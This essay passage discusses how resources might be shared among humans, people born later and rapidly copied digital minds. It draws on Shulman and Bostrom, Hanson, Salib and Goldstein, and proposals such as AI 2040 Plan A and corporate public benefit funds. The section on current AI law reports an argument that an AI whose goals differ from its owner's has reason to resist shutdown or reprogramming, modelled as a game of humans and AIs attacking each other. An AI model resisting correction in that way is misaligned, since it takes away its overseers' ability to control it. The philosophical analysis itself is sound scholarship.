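Bristol Bay's corporation expects about 12,000 descendants to enrol, and they were born over more than fifty years. Copying a digital mind could create that many new claimants in an afternoon. A digital mind is any mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an AI or an emulation of a particular human brain. If such a mind has interests of its own, so does an exact copy, which doesn't have to grow up first. Unlike some human births, copying a mind is nearly always deliberate. A company might do it to get workers, or a politician to get votes.

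### Thirty-three doublings

Suppose 8 billion humans and one digital mind divide everything equally by headcount, and every digital mind then makes one copy of itself each day.

| Day | Digital minds | Humans' combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 88% |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 48% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.7% |

If a single digital mind is copied and the number of copies doubles every day, digital minds will outnumber the world's roughly 8 billion humans on day 33. A human population growing by 1% a year would take about 2,300 years to double 33 times. Humans still make up more than 99% of the combined population on day 26, so nearly all of the fall in their share happens in the last week, while a human child takes about twenty years to grow up.

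Copies need hardware, so nobody could keep up this pace at first. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that manufacturers could expand production quickly as long as the hardware's output pays for it, until some other resource runs short. Even if the number of copies doubled only once a month, humans would lose their majority in under three years.

A reserve handles repeated copying hardly better than re-division does. If one digital mind and its copies keep doubling in number, a reserve that can provide for 8 billion newcomers runs out at about the 33rd doubling, and a reserve twice as large runs out one doubling later. An inheritance-only rule protects everybody except the copies, who get whatever their makers choose to give them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that firms and states may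 create digital minds while lacking a normal parent's instincts and sympathies.

### Workers who earn what they cost

A copy without an inheritance could try to work for a share, but the economist Robin Hanson's argument suggests it would fail. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that people learn to emulate human brains before they can design an AI of equal ability. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living.

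Suppose a lawyer is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn at least the lowest income she would accept for it. At today's wages it could, so she keeps making copies. Each new lawyer lowers pay a little, and she stops only when pay reaches that minimum. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could bring the whole profession's pay down to about the lowest wage that any of them will work for, unless somebody forcibly prevented it.

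Some copies would start in debt. If wages are still well above the minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and find life worth living while it pays off the loan.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two emulations to compete. Suppose hardware costs $1,000 a year and training costs $1 million, which the workers have to earn back within a year. Without the extra payment, ten copies would have to earn $101,000 each, but a million copies would need only $1,001 each. Hanson agreed that minimum wage laws could force pay higher but saw a drawback for places that passed them.

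Human wages could fall too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that this is highly plausible in the long run, once technological progress slows and land and energy limit production. In an Econlib summary of a conversation with Hanson, Bryan Caplan predicts that humans will still consume well above subsistence, while the machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to subsist. He expects wages to fall for both, so the humans must be living on something other than wages, presumably what they own.

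The copies would do most of the labor, but they would be no more able to acquire a share of resources than a human born without property after wages stop mattering, because they would have to spend all their pay on staying alive.

### Why a digital mind might have the stronger claim

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have stronger claims than humans for reasons other than their numbers. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Shulman and Bostrom think the name is insulting and call such a being a super-beneficiary. They list nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources.

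Digital minds could reproduce quickly and live on little energy. If the energy that supports one human for a month can support ten digital minds for a year, it provides 120 times as many months of life when used for digital minds. Fast copying would also let a firm delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware, so there might be enormous numbers of adult minds that could live for centuries but die within weeks. If it is bad to die young when others live out long lives, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources that let them go on living.

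Digital minds could also think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than humans. A thousandfold speed-up would give a mind a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Unlike copying, a speed-up benefits a mind that already exists, so it matters even to people who think we have no reason to create new minds.

Designers could also let a mind enjoy itself for more of the time, without the boredom and satiety that limit human enjoyment, and perhaps more intensely than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom support the second possibility by arguing that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance engineers would not have to copy. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much.

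If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds that are very easy to satisfy, such as a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. That seems a better reason to create such minds than to give them resources, since their desire is already satisfied. Minds with extremely strong desires would have a more obvious use for a large share, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is hard to compare the strength of different minds' desires.

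They also mention goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which a digital mind might have to a superhuman degree. The last of the nine ways concerns size. If well-being rises more slowly than the resources minds use as they get bigger, many tiny minds would produce the most well-being from a given amount of resources, while a few giant minds would if it rises faster. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

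*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates super-beneficiaries, individuals who benefit more than any human, with large numbers of minds whose claims add up. Fast reproduction, the first item on the paper's list, belongs to the second category. This objection seems right, and the distinction matters for allocation rules. Giving each mind an equal share limits what an individual with enormous needs can claim, but not the combined claim of a trillion copies with ordinary needs. Giving each family of copies one share has the opposite effect.

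### Payments, votes and a division of everything

Growth in the number of digital minds could, on its own, quickly make an equal basic income too small for humans to live on. A fund of $160 trillion a year would pay $20,000 to each of 8 billion humans. If a population of digital minds started at one and doubled 33 times, an equal payment to every human and digital mind would be about $9,600. After 43 doublings, it would be $18. Shulman and Bostrom expect equal payments to fall below what a human needs and towards what a digital mind can live on. If the fund were instead spent where it did the most good, it might support a digital mind for a year rather than a human for a day.

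Votes raise a similar problem. Under ordinary democratic principles, the copies would soon be an overwhelming majority of voters and could rewrite the laws on taxes and property. Voters who did not exist a month earlier could repeal a law that fixed everyone's share. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society has to either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

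Humans could claim a privilege over digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider two defences of this. One is that humans would have the stronger bargaining position at first. The other is that communities may favour their own members, as states now do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. They urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Favouring one's own community also might not exclude digital minds, since someone could be closer to an AI she works with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

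Another option is not to create super-beneficiaries at all. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would be an enormous loss if good new lives have great value.

They prefer a compromise, and compare three divisions:

- **A:** humans get all resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who wants to maximize total well-being should think C is about 99.99% as good as B. Ordinary humans might think C is at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy so large. So before anyone knows who will prevail, both sides have reason to make C more likely and A and B less likely.

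In their later propositions, which they put forward tentatively, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum provisions for humanity. On Thomas Kwa's estimate of the reachable universe, and again counting 100 billion stars to a galaxy, 8 billion people would get:

| Provision | All humans together | Each person |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth of the total for everybody | 0.0008% | 2 million stars |
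| Division C | 0.01% | 25 million stars |
| A tenth for existing humanity | 10% | A quarter of a galaxy |

A guarantee of a quadrillionth of the universe to everyone depends on who counts. If copies of a digital mind count, fifty doublings of one mind produce more than a quadrillion claimants, and their guaranteed shares add up to more than the whole universe.

The other two provisions set a total for humans but don't say how people born later would get any of it. If the 8 billion people alive at the baseline date took the whole 0.01%, a human born the next day would depend on inheritance, as under any other closed list. If all later humans had equal claims, they would dilute one another's shares but would have valuable protection against dilution by the copies.

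### How to tell whether a rule is fair to copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging a limit on fast copying of digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same limit for humans in similar circumstances. Suppose anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the machine, if only to keep their welfare systems solvent. So a limit on fast copying need not discriminate against digital minds, even though nobody now applies such a limit to humans.

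Bostrom and Shulman also hold that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, what they are made of and how they came into existence make no difference to their moral status. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment.

Some rules are easier to compare in the earlier example of ten people with 10 units each. One of them, Dora, now lives as an emulation, and everyone accepts that she has kept her 10 units. She wants to make 30 copies of herself.

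| Rule | Each of the other nine | Dora | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per lineage | 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Dora must endow each copy with 1 unit, so she can make nine | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| At most two copies, with equal claims | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Existing holdings protected, while the total doubles and everyone shares the growth | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal claims for all | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

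### One claim per lineage

Under the first rule, Dora and her copies share her original claim, so copying doesn't increase the family's total or reduce what outsiders get. Shulman and Bostrom mention a political version, in which people who duplicate themselves have to share their votes with the duplicates.

This seems fair on the first day, when the 31 Doras are indistinguishable. But Hanson points out that copies begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. After a century, one of them may be a composer who hasn't spoken to the others for decades. She would then be at least as separate a person as an identical twin, and identical twins each get a full claim even though they came from one embryo.

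Unlike a twin, however, the composer remembers deciding to make the copies, so she can't say as easily as a child can that she had no part in the choice. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their younger selves did, and suggest that closely related copies might likewise share rights and responsibilities. Such shared responsibility makes the rule easier to defend for Dora's family than for the children of a large human family. The argument gives less support to charging an AI for copies that a company made without asking it.

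The rule also treats minds differently because of their origins. If someone designed a mind from scratch that happened to match the composer exactly, it would start its own lineage and could claim a full share. Makers who wanted more shares would therefore build new minds, or alter copies until they no longer counted as copies. Somebody would have to decide how much alteration turns a copy into a new mind.

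Restarting a copy that has been switched off for fifty years creates no new claim, which is an advantage of the rule. But the other copies may have spent the family's units in the meantime, so the rule would have to reserve some units for paused members.

### An endowment from the maker

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that prospective parents could post a bond large enough to meet a new mind's needs. Making human parents pay is difficult because the child may already exist when they run out of money. With digital minds, the authorities could avoid this problem by refusing to let a mind run until the bond is posted.

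If each copy must have 1 unit, Dora can make nine copies and keep 1 of her 10 units. If each must have 10, she can make only one copy, and she has to give it everything she has. Hanson's loans to new copies would be illegal. These limits wrong no one who exists, though they might prevent the existence of many copies who would have thought their lives worth living.

A maker who wants servants could try to get around the rule by designing a million minds that love to serve him and want nothing except electricity. A bond based on their needs would then be tiny. Requiring a real share for each servant would cost him more, unless he also designed them to give it back. The law could forbid them from giving it away, but they might still use it as he wished.

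Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough to protect such minds. A maker can engineer consent, or copy one unusually compliant individual until there is an enormous exploited underclass. Yet they don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives. Human parents also try to pass on their values, and in the earlier paper Shulman and Bostrom observe that a programmer may have no neutral default to use. That is a good reply to the objection that makers must not choose a mind's preferences at all, but it doesn't justify choosing the preferences most profitable for the maker.

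The rule is least fair to digital minds that want to reproduce as slowly as humans. Suppose an emulated couple and their human neighbours each want one child in thirty years. If only the emulated couple must post a very large bond in advance, the rule treats them differently because of what they are made of. It would be fairer to require the bond only from people, human or digital, who reproduce faster than a human family could.

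### Limits on copying

A quota could apply in the same way. Suppose nobody may create more than ten new people in a century. If every copy got its own quota, ten rounds of copying would turn one mind into more than 8 billion. So new people, human or digital, would have to share their maker's quota for their first hundred years. This limit wouldn't affect most human families, but one digital mind could become at most about eleven in a century. The quota would apply whatever a mind is made of, and it would make dilution far slower than daily copying would.

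Enforcing it would be difficult, since one uninspected machine is enough to start the 33 doublings. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw.

Some illegal copies would exist anyway. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. But those copies would be no more to blame than children whose parents had them to win a larger share, and they would have fewer rights than minds with the same abilities and experiences whose makers had a permit.

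A quota on digital minds is harder to apply when minds can be paused. If the quota applies each time a mind starts to run, someone who switches off for repairs will need a permit to wake up, as though a patient needed one to come out of a coma. If restarting never counts, a maker can create a billion minds before the quota takes effect, store them, and run them later.

It would be better to ask whether the restarted mind continues a life that nobody else is continuing. Dora passes this test when she wakes after a pause, but last year's backup of her fails it if she is still running, because starting the backup adds a person. By the same test, a mind that ran before the baseline date and restarted long after it would not be later-born and should keep its share, unless another copy had kept running in the meantime.

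### Protected holdings and shared growth

The next rule in the table lets existing holders keep what they have and divides everything new among everyone. When the total doubles from 100 to 200, each original holder's wealth rises from 10 units to 12.5, but their share falls from 10% to 6.25%.

Sustained growth would make the privilege almost irrelevant. If the total reached 10,000 units and nobody made more copies, each original holder would have 257.5 units and each copy 247.5. But with a fixed stock of galaxies, there would be no growth to divide, so the copies would get nothing.

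A rule that protects baseline holdings must also specify whose holdings it covers. Protecting everyone who held something at the baseline date treats humans and digital minds alike, but it leaves later-born humans as unprotected as later copies of digital minds. Protecting humans as a group would help those later-born humans, but it would deny the same protection to an emulated child with a mind identical to a human child's. Shulman and Bostrom compare human privileges to society's support for elderly and disabled people, who can be expensive to care for. That analogy supports giving humans enough to live well, since their bodies cost more to maintain, but it gives much less support to giving each human a quarter of a galaxy.

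If a majority has the power to abolish a minority's privilege, the privilege lasts only as long as the majority chooses to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the privilege and who design their successors to want the same. They think makers might add this preference gently enough to cause no inner conflict. The minds might well be content, but their consent would be of the same kind as the servants', and humans would have both designed it and benefited from it.

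### Equal claims for every mind

Giving every mind an equal claim avoids privileging any of them, but it requires a way to count minds. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If each run counts as a claimant, a maker of digital minds can double his household's shares by running duplicates, even though they add no new thoughts. If identical runs count as one, they become two claimants as soon as one of them sees something different, which seems too small an event to create a claim to a galaxy.

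Speed causes a similar difficulty. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human can have as many years of experience as a thousand minds running at human speed, but a headcount counts it once and them a thousand times. Dividing resources by headcount assumes that claimants are roughly alike and that nobody can create a billion of them on demand. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman, in their list of propositions, try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the concepts behind it may not fit digital minds.

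If every mind, human or digital, had an equal claim, a maker with 8.6 billion obedient digital ones would control more than half of all resources. The maker wouldn't need to keep them running if they kept their claims after being registered and put in storage. If only running minds had claims, anyone able to pause a mind could cancel its claim. Equal claims can therefore work only alongside another rule that limits copying or makes the maker pay.

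### What the law gives an AI now

A right to own property is different from a claim to be given some. A person born with nothing has the right to own a house, but that right doesn't oblige anyone to give her one. The most developed recent proposal for AI rights concerns only the right to own property.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that sufficiently capable AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although nobody thinks they can suffer. Salib and Goldstein's aim is to protect humans. AI systems now have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that create them. If an AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI has a reason to resist.

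A 2024 draft of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* models the conflict as a game. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with fewer points than if neither had.

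Enforceable contracts also let humans and AIs trade. Each exchange earns each side only 3 points, but after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. Rights that only protect AIs from harm are less useful for discouraging attacks, because humans bear the burden and AIs have little reason to trust humans to respect those rights.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace, even in the model. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. They also leave out impatience, saying it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less to a party than the one before, its gains can't total more than 3,000 points however long the trading lasts, so two impatient parties could still prefer war.

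If the proposal works, AIs will gradually acquire a share of the world's resources by selling things that humans want. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to buy the resources they value more than humans do, and note that this trade ends once those resources have changed hands. Humans would be richer and healthier in return, but their children would inherit a smaller fraction of the world's resources. After that, trade would depend on whether human work was still worth buying. It might be if AIs were short of computer chips, which humans don't need, but the argument for peace would fail if AIs were short of energy, because humans need it too.

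Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AIs a right to reproduce, because copying is so easy that AIs could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. Under their proposal, an AI could own a galaxy but could not freely create heirs to it. Salib and Goldstein also oppose rights to privacy and self-improvement, and take no firm position on voting rights.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for AI rights. It compares AIs that can't refuse work or keep their earnings to slaves and serfs, and argues that economies built on unfree labour have grown more slowly than free ones. It is less certain how well the comparison applies to AIs, because a company can design them to work willingly.

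Lawmakers have so far moved against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law ruling it out in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Some AI companies have taken small voluntary steps. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman had recommended spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running the most advanced AIs on storing enough information to reconstruct them, so that people could compensate them later if they turned out to be owed something. A stored model could be restarted, but Anthropic's promise doesn't give it any share of resources.

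### If no AI has interests

All the claims in this section require a mind with interests. If no AI has interests, then 8.6 billion copies of one are only tools, and making them adds no claimants. The copies still make their owner richer, which matters to later-born humans for the same reasons that any other gain in wealth does.

There is serious disagreement about whether a computer program could be conscious. The 2024 draft by Salib and Goldstein describes theories on which consciousness depends on quantum effects in biological brains, and others on which feeling pleasure and pain requires a body. Other theories would allow a suitable program to be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present AIs are conscious to some degree. Bella Forristal, introducing Cody Fenwick's article on the moral status of digital minds for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes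 work on this kind of problem as very neglected.

Even if conscious AI is possible, companies may have no reason to build it. *Digital Minds* points out that the designs that produce consciousness might have little commercial value, though some leading researchers are pursuing designs with features that certain theories associate with consciousness.

The draft says that wrongly giving AIs basic protections would be harmful but not disastrous, while denying protections to minds that deserve them could be a moral catastrophe. This is plausible for a rule against cruelty, but mistakenly giving AIs equal shares could do far more harm. After 33 doublings, humans would have given up 52% of all resources to machines for which nothing can go well or badly, and people born later would have lost their part of it for no one's benefit. While the doubt lasts, it therefore makes sense to protect AIs from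 harm more readily than to give them shares, and to avoid mass-producing minds whose status nobody can determine.

Emulated humans would raise the question of what digital minds are owed even if no designed AI ever had interests. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious and that a person could survive by becoming one, much as people survive a coma. People who believe that only living brains are conscious will disagree, but Hanson points out that an emulation would act as if it had feelings, so many people would believe it did. It would remember signing the deeds to its house and would expect to go on living there.

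Suppose a man with 10 units dies while a machine scans his brain, and the resulting emulation claims his property. If the emulation is the same man, he keeps his 10 units, perhaps for thousands of years, and his daughter inherits nothing. If it is a new person, it owns nothing and she can inherit all 10. A court would have to choose between these outcomes even if it had never heard a claim from an AI.

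## Allocation rules that leave room for later people

The daughter in that case has to fight for her father's 10 units because she has no other way to get any. Several recent proposals would give people like her another way. The most detailed is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, people receive both an income and a claim on space, but only the income clearly extends to people born later.

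The income is a "citizen's dividend", which voters introduce when AI can do most white-collar jobs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it rises with the supply of computing power, from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A baby born in 2036 would presumably qualify, because the government pays every person every year. The rules for space appear in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept them out of the main text because they feared that auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

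### Tickets that people can sell

In the epilogue, claims on space are spread widely once superintelligence exists, and people can trade them for assets on Earth. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls these claims "tickets" and puts each at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. On Kwa's estimate of what is reachable, one ticket would cover about as much matter as two Milky Ways.

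Anyone born after the handout depends on her parents keeping their tickets. A couple with two tickets and two children can leave one to each child. If the couple sells both and spends the money, their descendants have no claim on space unless they can afford to buy a ticket.

The same reader doubts that many people would sell, because all the money on Earth could buy out only a small minority. The world's assets are now worth about $500 trillion, so buyers who gave up everything they owned could pay at most $50,000 for each of 10 billion tickets. According to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would raise the most they could pay to $10 million per ticket. But that is only about six years of the dividend at its 2035 level, so few people would need to sell.

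People sometimes sell when they don't need to. A critic of the epilogue compares the design to voucher privatisation in Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. The supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. A thirty-year wait would at least let some children grow up and debate the decision with their parents before any sale.

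The epilogue also mentions giving 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. If that means their behaviour during the transition to advanced AI, nobody born afterwards can qualify, and people alive now have a reason to pretend to be altruistic.

One of the scenario's authors told a commenter that by this stage people should mostly hand such questions to AIs, and that the epilogue sketches what the answers might look like. How later-born people fared would then depend on whose wishes the AIs considered. If the AIs added up the wishes of everyone alive in 2040, people born later would count only as far as those alive then cared about them.

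### Handing out space in rounds

The supplement's staged variant would distribute 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Suppose there are 20 billion galaxies, so each round hands out 2 billion. Nobody dies, and the population is 8 billion at the first round, 16 billion at the second and 100 billion at the third. After three rounds, each person has this many galaxies:

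| Who receives a part of each round | The first 8 billion people | The 8 billion born in the first century | The 84 billion born in the next nine centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 0.395 | 0.145 | 0.020 |
| Only people born since the last round | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.024 |

If each round is split equally among everyone alive, the oldest people collect three times. If each round goes only to newcomers, those born in the first century catch up completely, but the 84 billion newcomers at the third round barely gain because there are so many of them. Even if that round gave them all 16 billion remaining galaxies, they would have only 0.19 of a galaxy each, and anyone born afterwards would get nothing.

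The long gaps create another problem if people still die before they are 100. A woman born in year 150 would never see a round. A small round every twenty years would reach everybody at least once.

The critic of the epilogue would instead have people allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years now, and leave each further shell of the same depth to a future competition or civic process. Nobody can reach the second shell for 1,000 years, so leaving it unallocated wastes little. On the earlier figures, the first allocation would cover about 15 million stars, or one for every 530 people alive today, and the second shell would contain several times as many.

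But whoever owns the outer edge of the first shell has the best launch sites for the second. The owners could send probes before the second shell is allocated, or use what they own to win the competition for it. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for people who had used earlier winnings to augment themselves. A newcomer in year 1,000 would face rivals with centuries of preparation, so she would do better under an equal division or a lottery than in a contest.

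To address the worry about cloning, the critic proposes treating all the clones of one person as one claimant, though this rule has its own problems when the clones grow apart. Someone might instead produce children who aren't clones and force them to share their maker's aims. The critic thinks this could violate the universal rights that the epilogue proposes.

Each round could be divided in proportion to how long people had lived since the previous one, which would remove most of the gain from cloning just before a count. If rounds were a century apart, a clone made the day before the count would receive about 1/36,500 of a full share. But this wouldn't stop people from gaining by cloning 90 years before the count, so a limit on rapid copying would still be necessary.

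### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's other idea is to ban people from selling, pledging or leasing out their claims. The law already forbids people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The ban would hurt holders who would rather have money, and some of them might have good reasons, such as wanting to start a business on Earth.

On its own, the ban also harms later-born people, who couldn't buy a claim even if they had the money. If parents can pass their claims on, later-born people can get one only by inheritance, and the ban protects children whose parents would have sold. If claims return to a common pool when a holder dies, newborns can receive them, as descendants do in Bristol Bay, but the pool stays empty while nobody dies.

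People would try to disguise sales. If the rule allowed gifts within a family, a buyer could ask the owner to adopt him. He could also let the owner keep the title and pay for whatever the galaxy produced. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, even if they only mine it and send the output home, and owners would presumably be free to sell that output. But a contract to sell all of it for the next million years would amount to selling the galaxy, so the ban would need to limit how far ahead owners could promise their output. The same limit would protect children from contracts their parents had signed.

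### What a newborn gets from the state

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces the income. It does not consider how much tax a state raises or how.

Citizens have little control under a basic income, because the state simply pays them cash. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and pays out the dividends, so citizens influence companies through a government that is also a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, people own the assets themselves. At the far end of the range, each citizen owns some actual equipment, fitted with a kill switch that can shut it down. (Basic services, such as free food and housing, raise the separate issue of whether people may choose what to spend their transfers on.)

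The argument for more control is that states may stop supporting people whose labour they no longer need. Workers can strike, and owners of robots with kill switches could similarly withhold labour by switching the robots off. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour they don't value highly, especially the old.

For a child born after the scheme begins, more control for existing citizens generally means less automatic provision:

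| Scheme | Does a later-born child get something automatically? | Who pays for her |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes, if the law covers everyone alive | Other recipients, unless the budget grows |
| Basic services | Yes, when she uses them | Taxpayers |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Yes, if it pays everyone alive | Other recipients |
| Universal basic capital | No, unless the state endows each birth | Taxpayers or existing owners |
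| Capital with kill switches | No, unless the state gives her equipment too | Taxpayers or existing owners |

A payment to everyone alive automatically includes newborns, but an asset that somebody already owns stays with its owner. Giving newborns a share of capital is possible but expensive. The UN expects 132.5 million births in 2026, or about 1.6% of the world's population. If nobody died, giving each newborn an equal share would take 1.6% of all capital every year, or about a third of capital income at a 5% return.

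Parents could also use up what a scheme provides. Under basic capital they might sell their assets, and under a basic income they might borrow against future payments, including those due to their children. Trammell and Ho mention restrictions on sales and borrowing. One reason they give for the state to provide capital, rather than leave people to buy it with their basic income, is that widespread ownership protects other people too, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone. A later-born child with no assets would share that protection, but only as long as the many owners didn't combine against her.

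Of these designs, a sovereign wealth fund seems best for people born later. It can include a child from birth without taking assets from named owners, and she gains a say in running it when she can vote. A state that uses basic capital can treat her equally only if it passes a second law to cover births and keeps that law in force.

### Two companies' funds

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund as one of several "people-first policy ideas". The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal as covering "every citizen", including people who don't invest in financial markets. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI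 companies to work out.

"Every citizen" could mean whoever is a citizen when the fund makes a payment, which would include a child born in 2050. It could also mean that each citizen receives a personal stake when the fund begins, which would exclude her. Legislators creating the fund would have to choose between these meanings. Either way, the fund excludes foreigners, so a child born in a country without AI companies would need a fund from her own government.

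On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund inside the company, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline Anthropic hasn't yet disclosed. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15%.

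When Anthropic announced its public benefit fund, it said the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations" (quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*, 2026). The company did not name the populations, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that it gave no eligibility criteria or timetable either. The plan therefore leaves open whether people born later would be included.

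Each person's share would be small. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) values the first 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on what investors expected the company to be worth. Divided among everyone on Earth, $100 billion comes to about $12 each.

Musk responded that he would recommend "giving the shares directly to the public". That would put the shares beyond the control of Anthropic's board, but it would benefit only people alive at the time and anyone they chose to pass shares to. A fund that kept its shares and spent only the returns could pay people for centuries. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Unless the rules require the fund to keep its shares, its managers could spend everything on people alive now.

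### Leases and taxes on estates

Under a time-limited lease, a holder uses an asset for a set number of years and then returns it to the public. This can cost present holders very little. If an asset pays a steady income and investors discount the future at 5% a year, 99 years of use are worth about 99% as much as owning it forever. When the lease ends, the public has the whole asset to share with people who weren't yet born when it began.

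A 99-year lease works because people who discount the future care little about what happens after it ends. Someone who expects to live for 10,000 years and doesn't discount would value the same lease at only about 1% of full ownership. Leases would therefore be much easier to introduce before anyone expects to live that long.

If all leases ended together, the last years would bring the struggle that Madison predicted for Jefferson's expiring laws. The dates can be staggered across a century instead. In the ten-person example, suppose one unit in every hundred comes up for renewal each year, and the public leases it again in equal parts to everyone alive. After Ann and Ben have their five children, the ten founders' holdings fall gradually:

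| Years after the births | Each founder | Each child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 8.33 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The final figures are the same as under re-division, but the childless holders have a century to adjust. The rule also works if nobody dies. But large families still gain resources that other people lose, and a child has to wait a hundred years for an equal share. Holders might also burn up a star just before returning it. To prevent that, the public could charge them for the energy they used or require a deposit.

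An inheritance tax raises nothing from people who don't die, so a government would have to tax them at other times. Britain already taxes some trusts this way, charging them up to 6% of their value every ten years, and a government could apply the same charge to long-lived people. At the full 6%, a fortune that otherwise grew as fast as the economy would lose about 46% of its share over a century. But a fortune that outgrew the economy by just over 0.6 percentage points a year could pay the charge and keep its share forever, so the rate would have to rise with the richest families' returns.

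### Relying on markets and elections

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that the far future needs no radically new institutions. They want markets, with democratic governments to correct market failures, and they oppose both common ownership of space and equal allocation among all present and future people. They say common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, while very fragmented ownership lets individual holdouts block useful projects. They would prefer clear property rights in medium-sized pieces, even if the first to arrive get them.

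They don't expect the first owners to dominate forever. Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources towards whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes.

In a market, though, "values most" means "will pay most". Cora, who has nothing, can't outbid anyone for a galaxy, however much she would gain from it. The competitors who overtook Standard Oil also lived in an economy where people could build up capital by working and starting businesses. If machines do both for existing owners, resources may change hands constantly without any reaching a newcomer.

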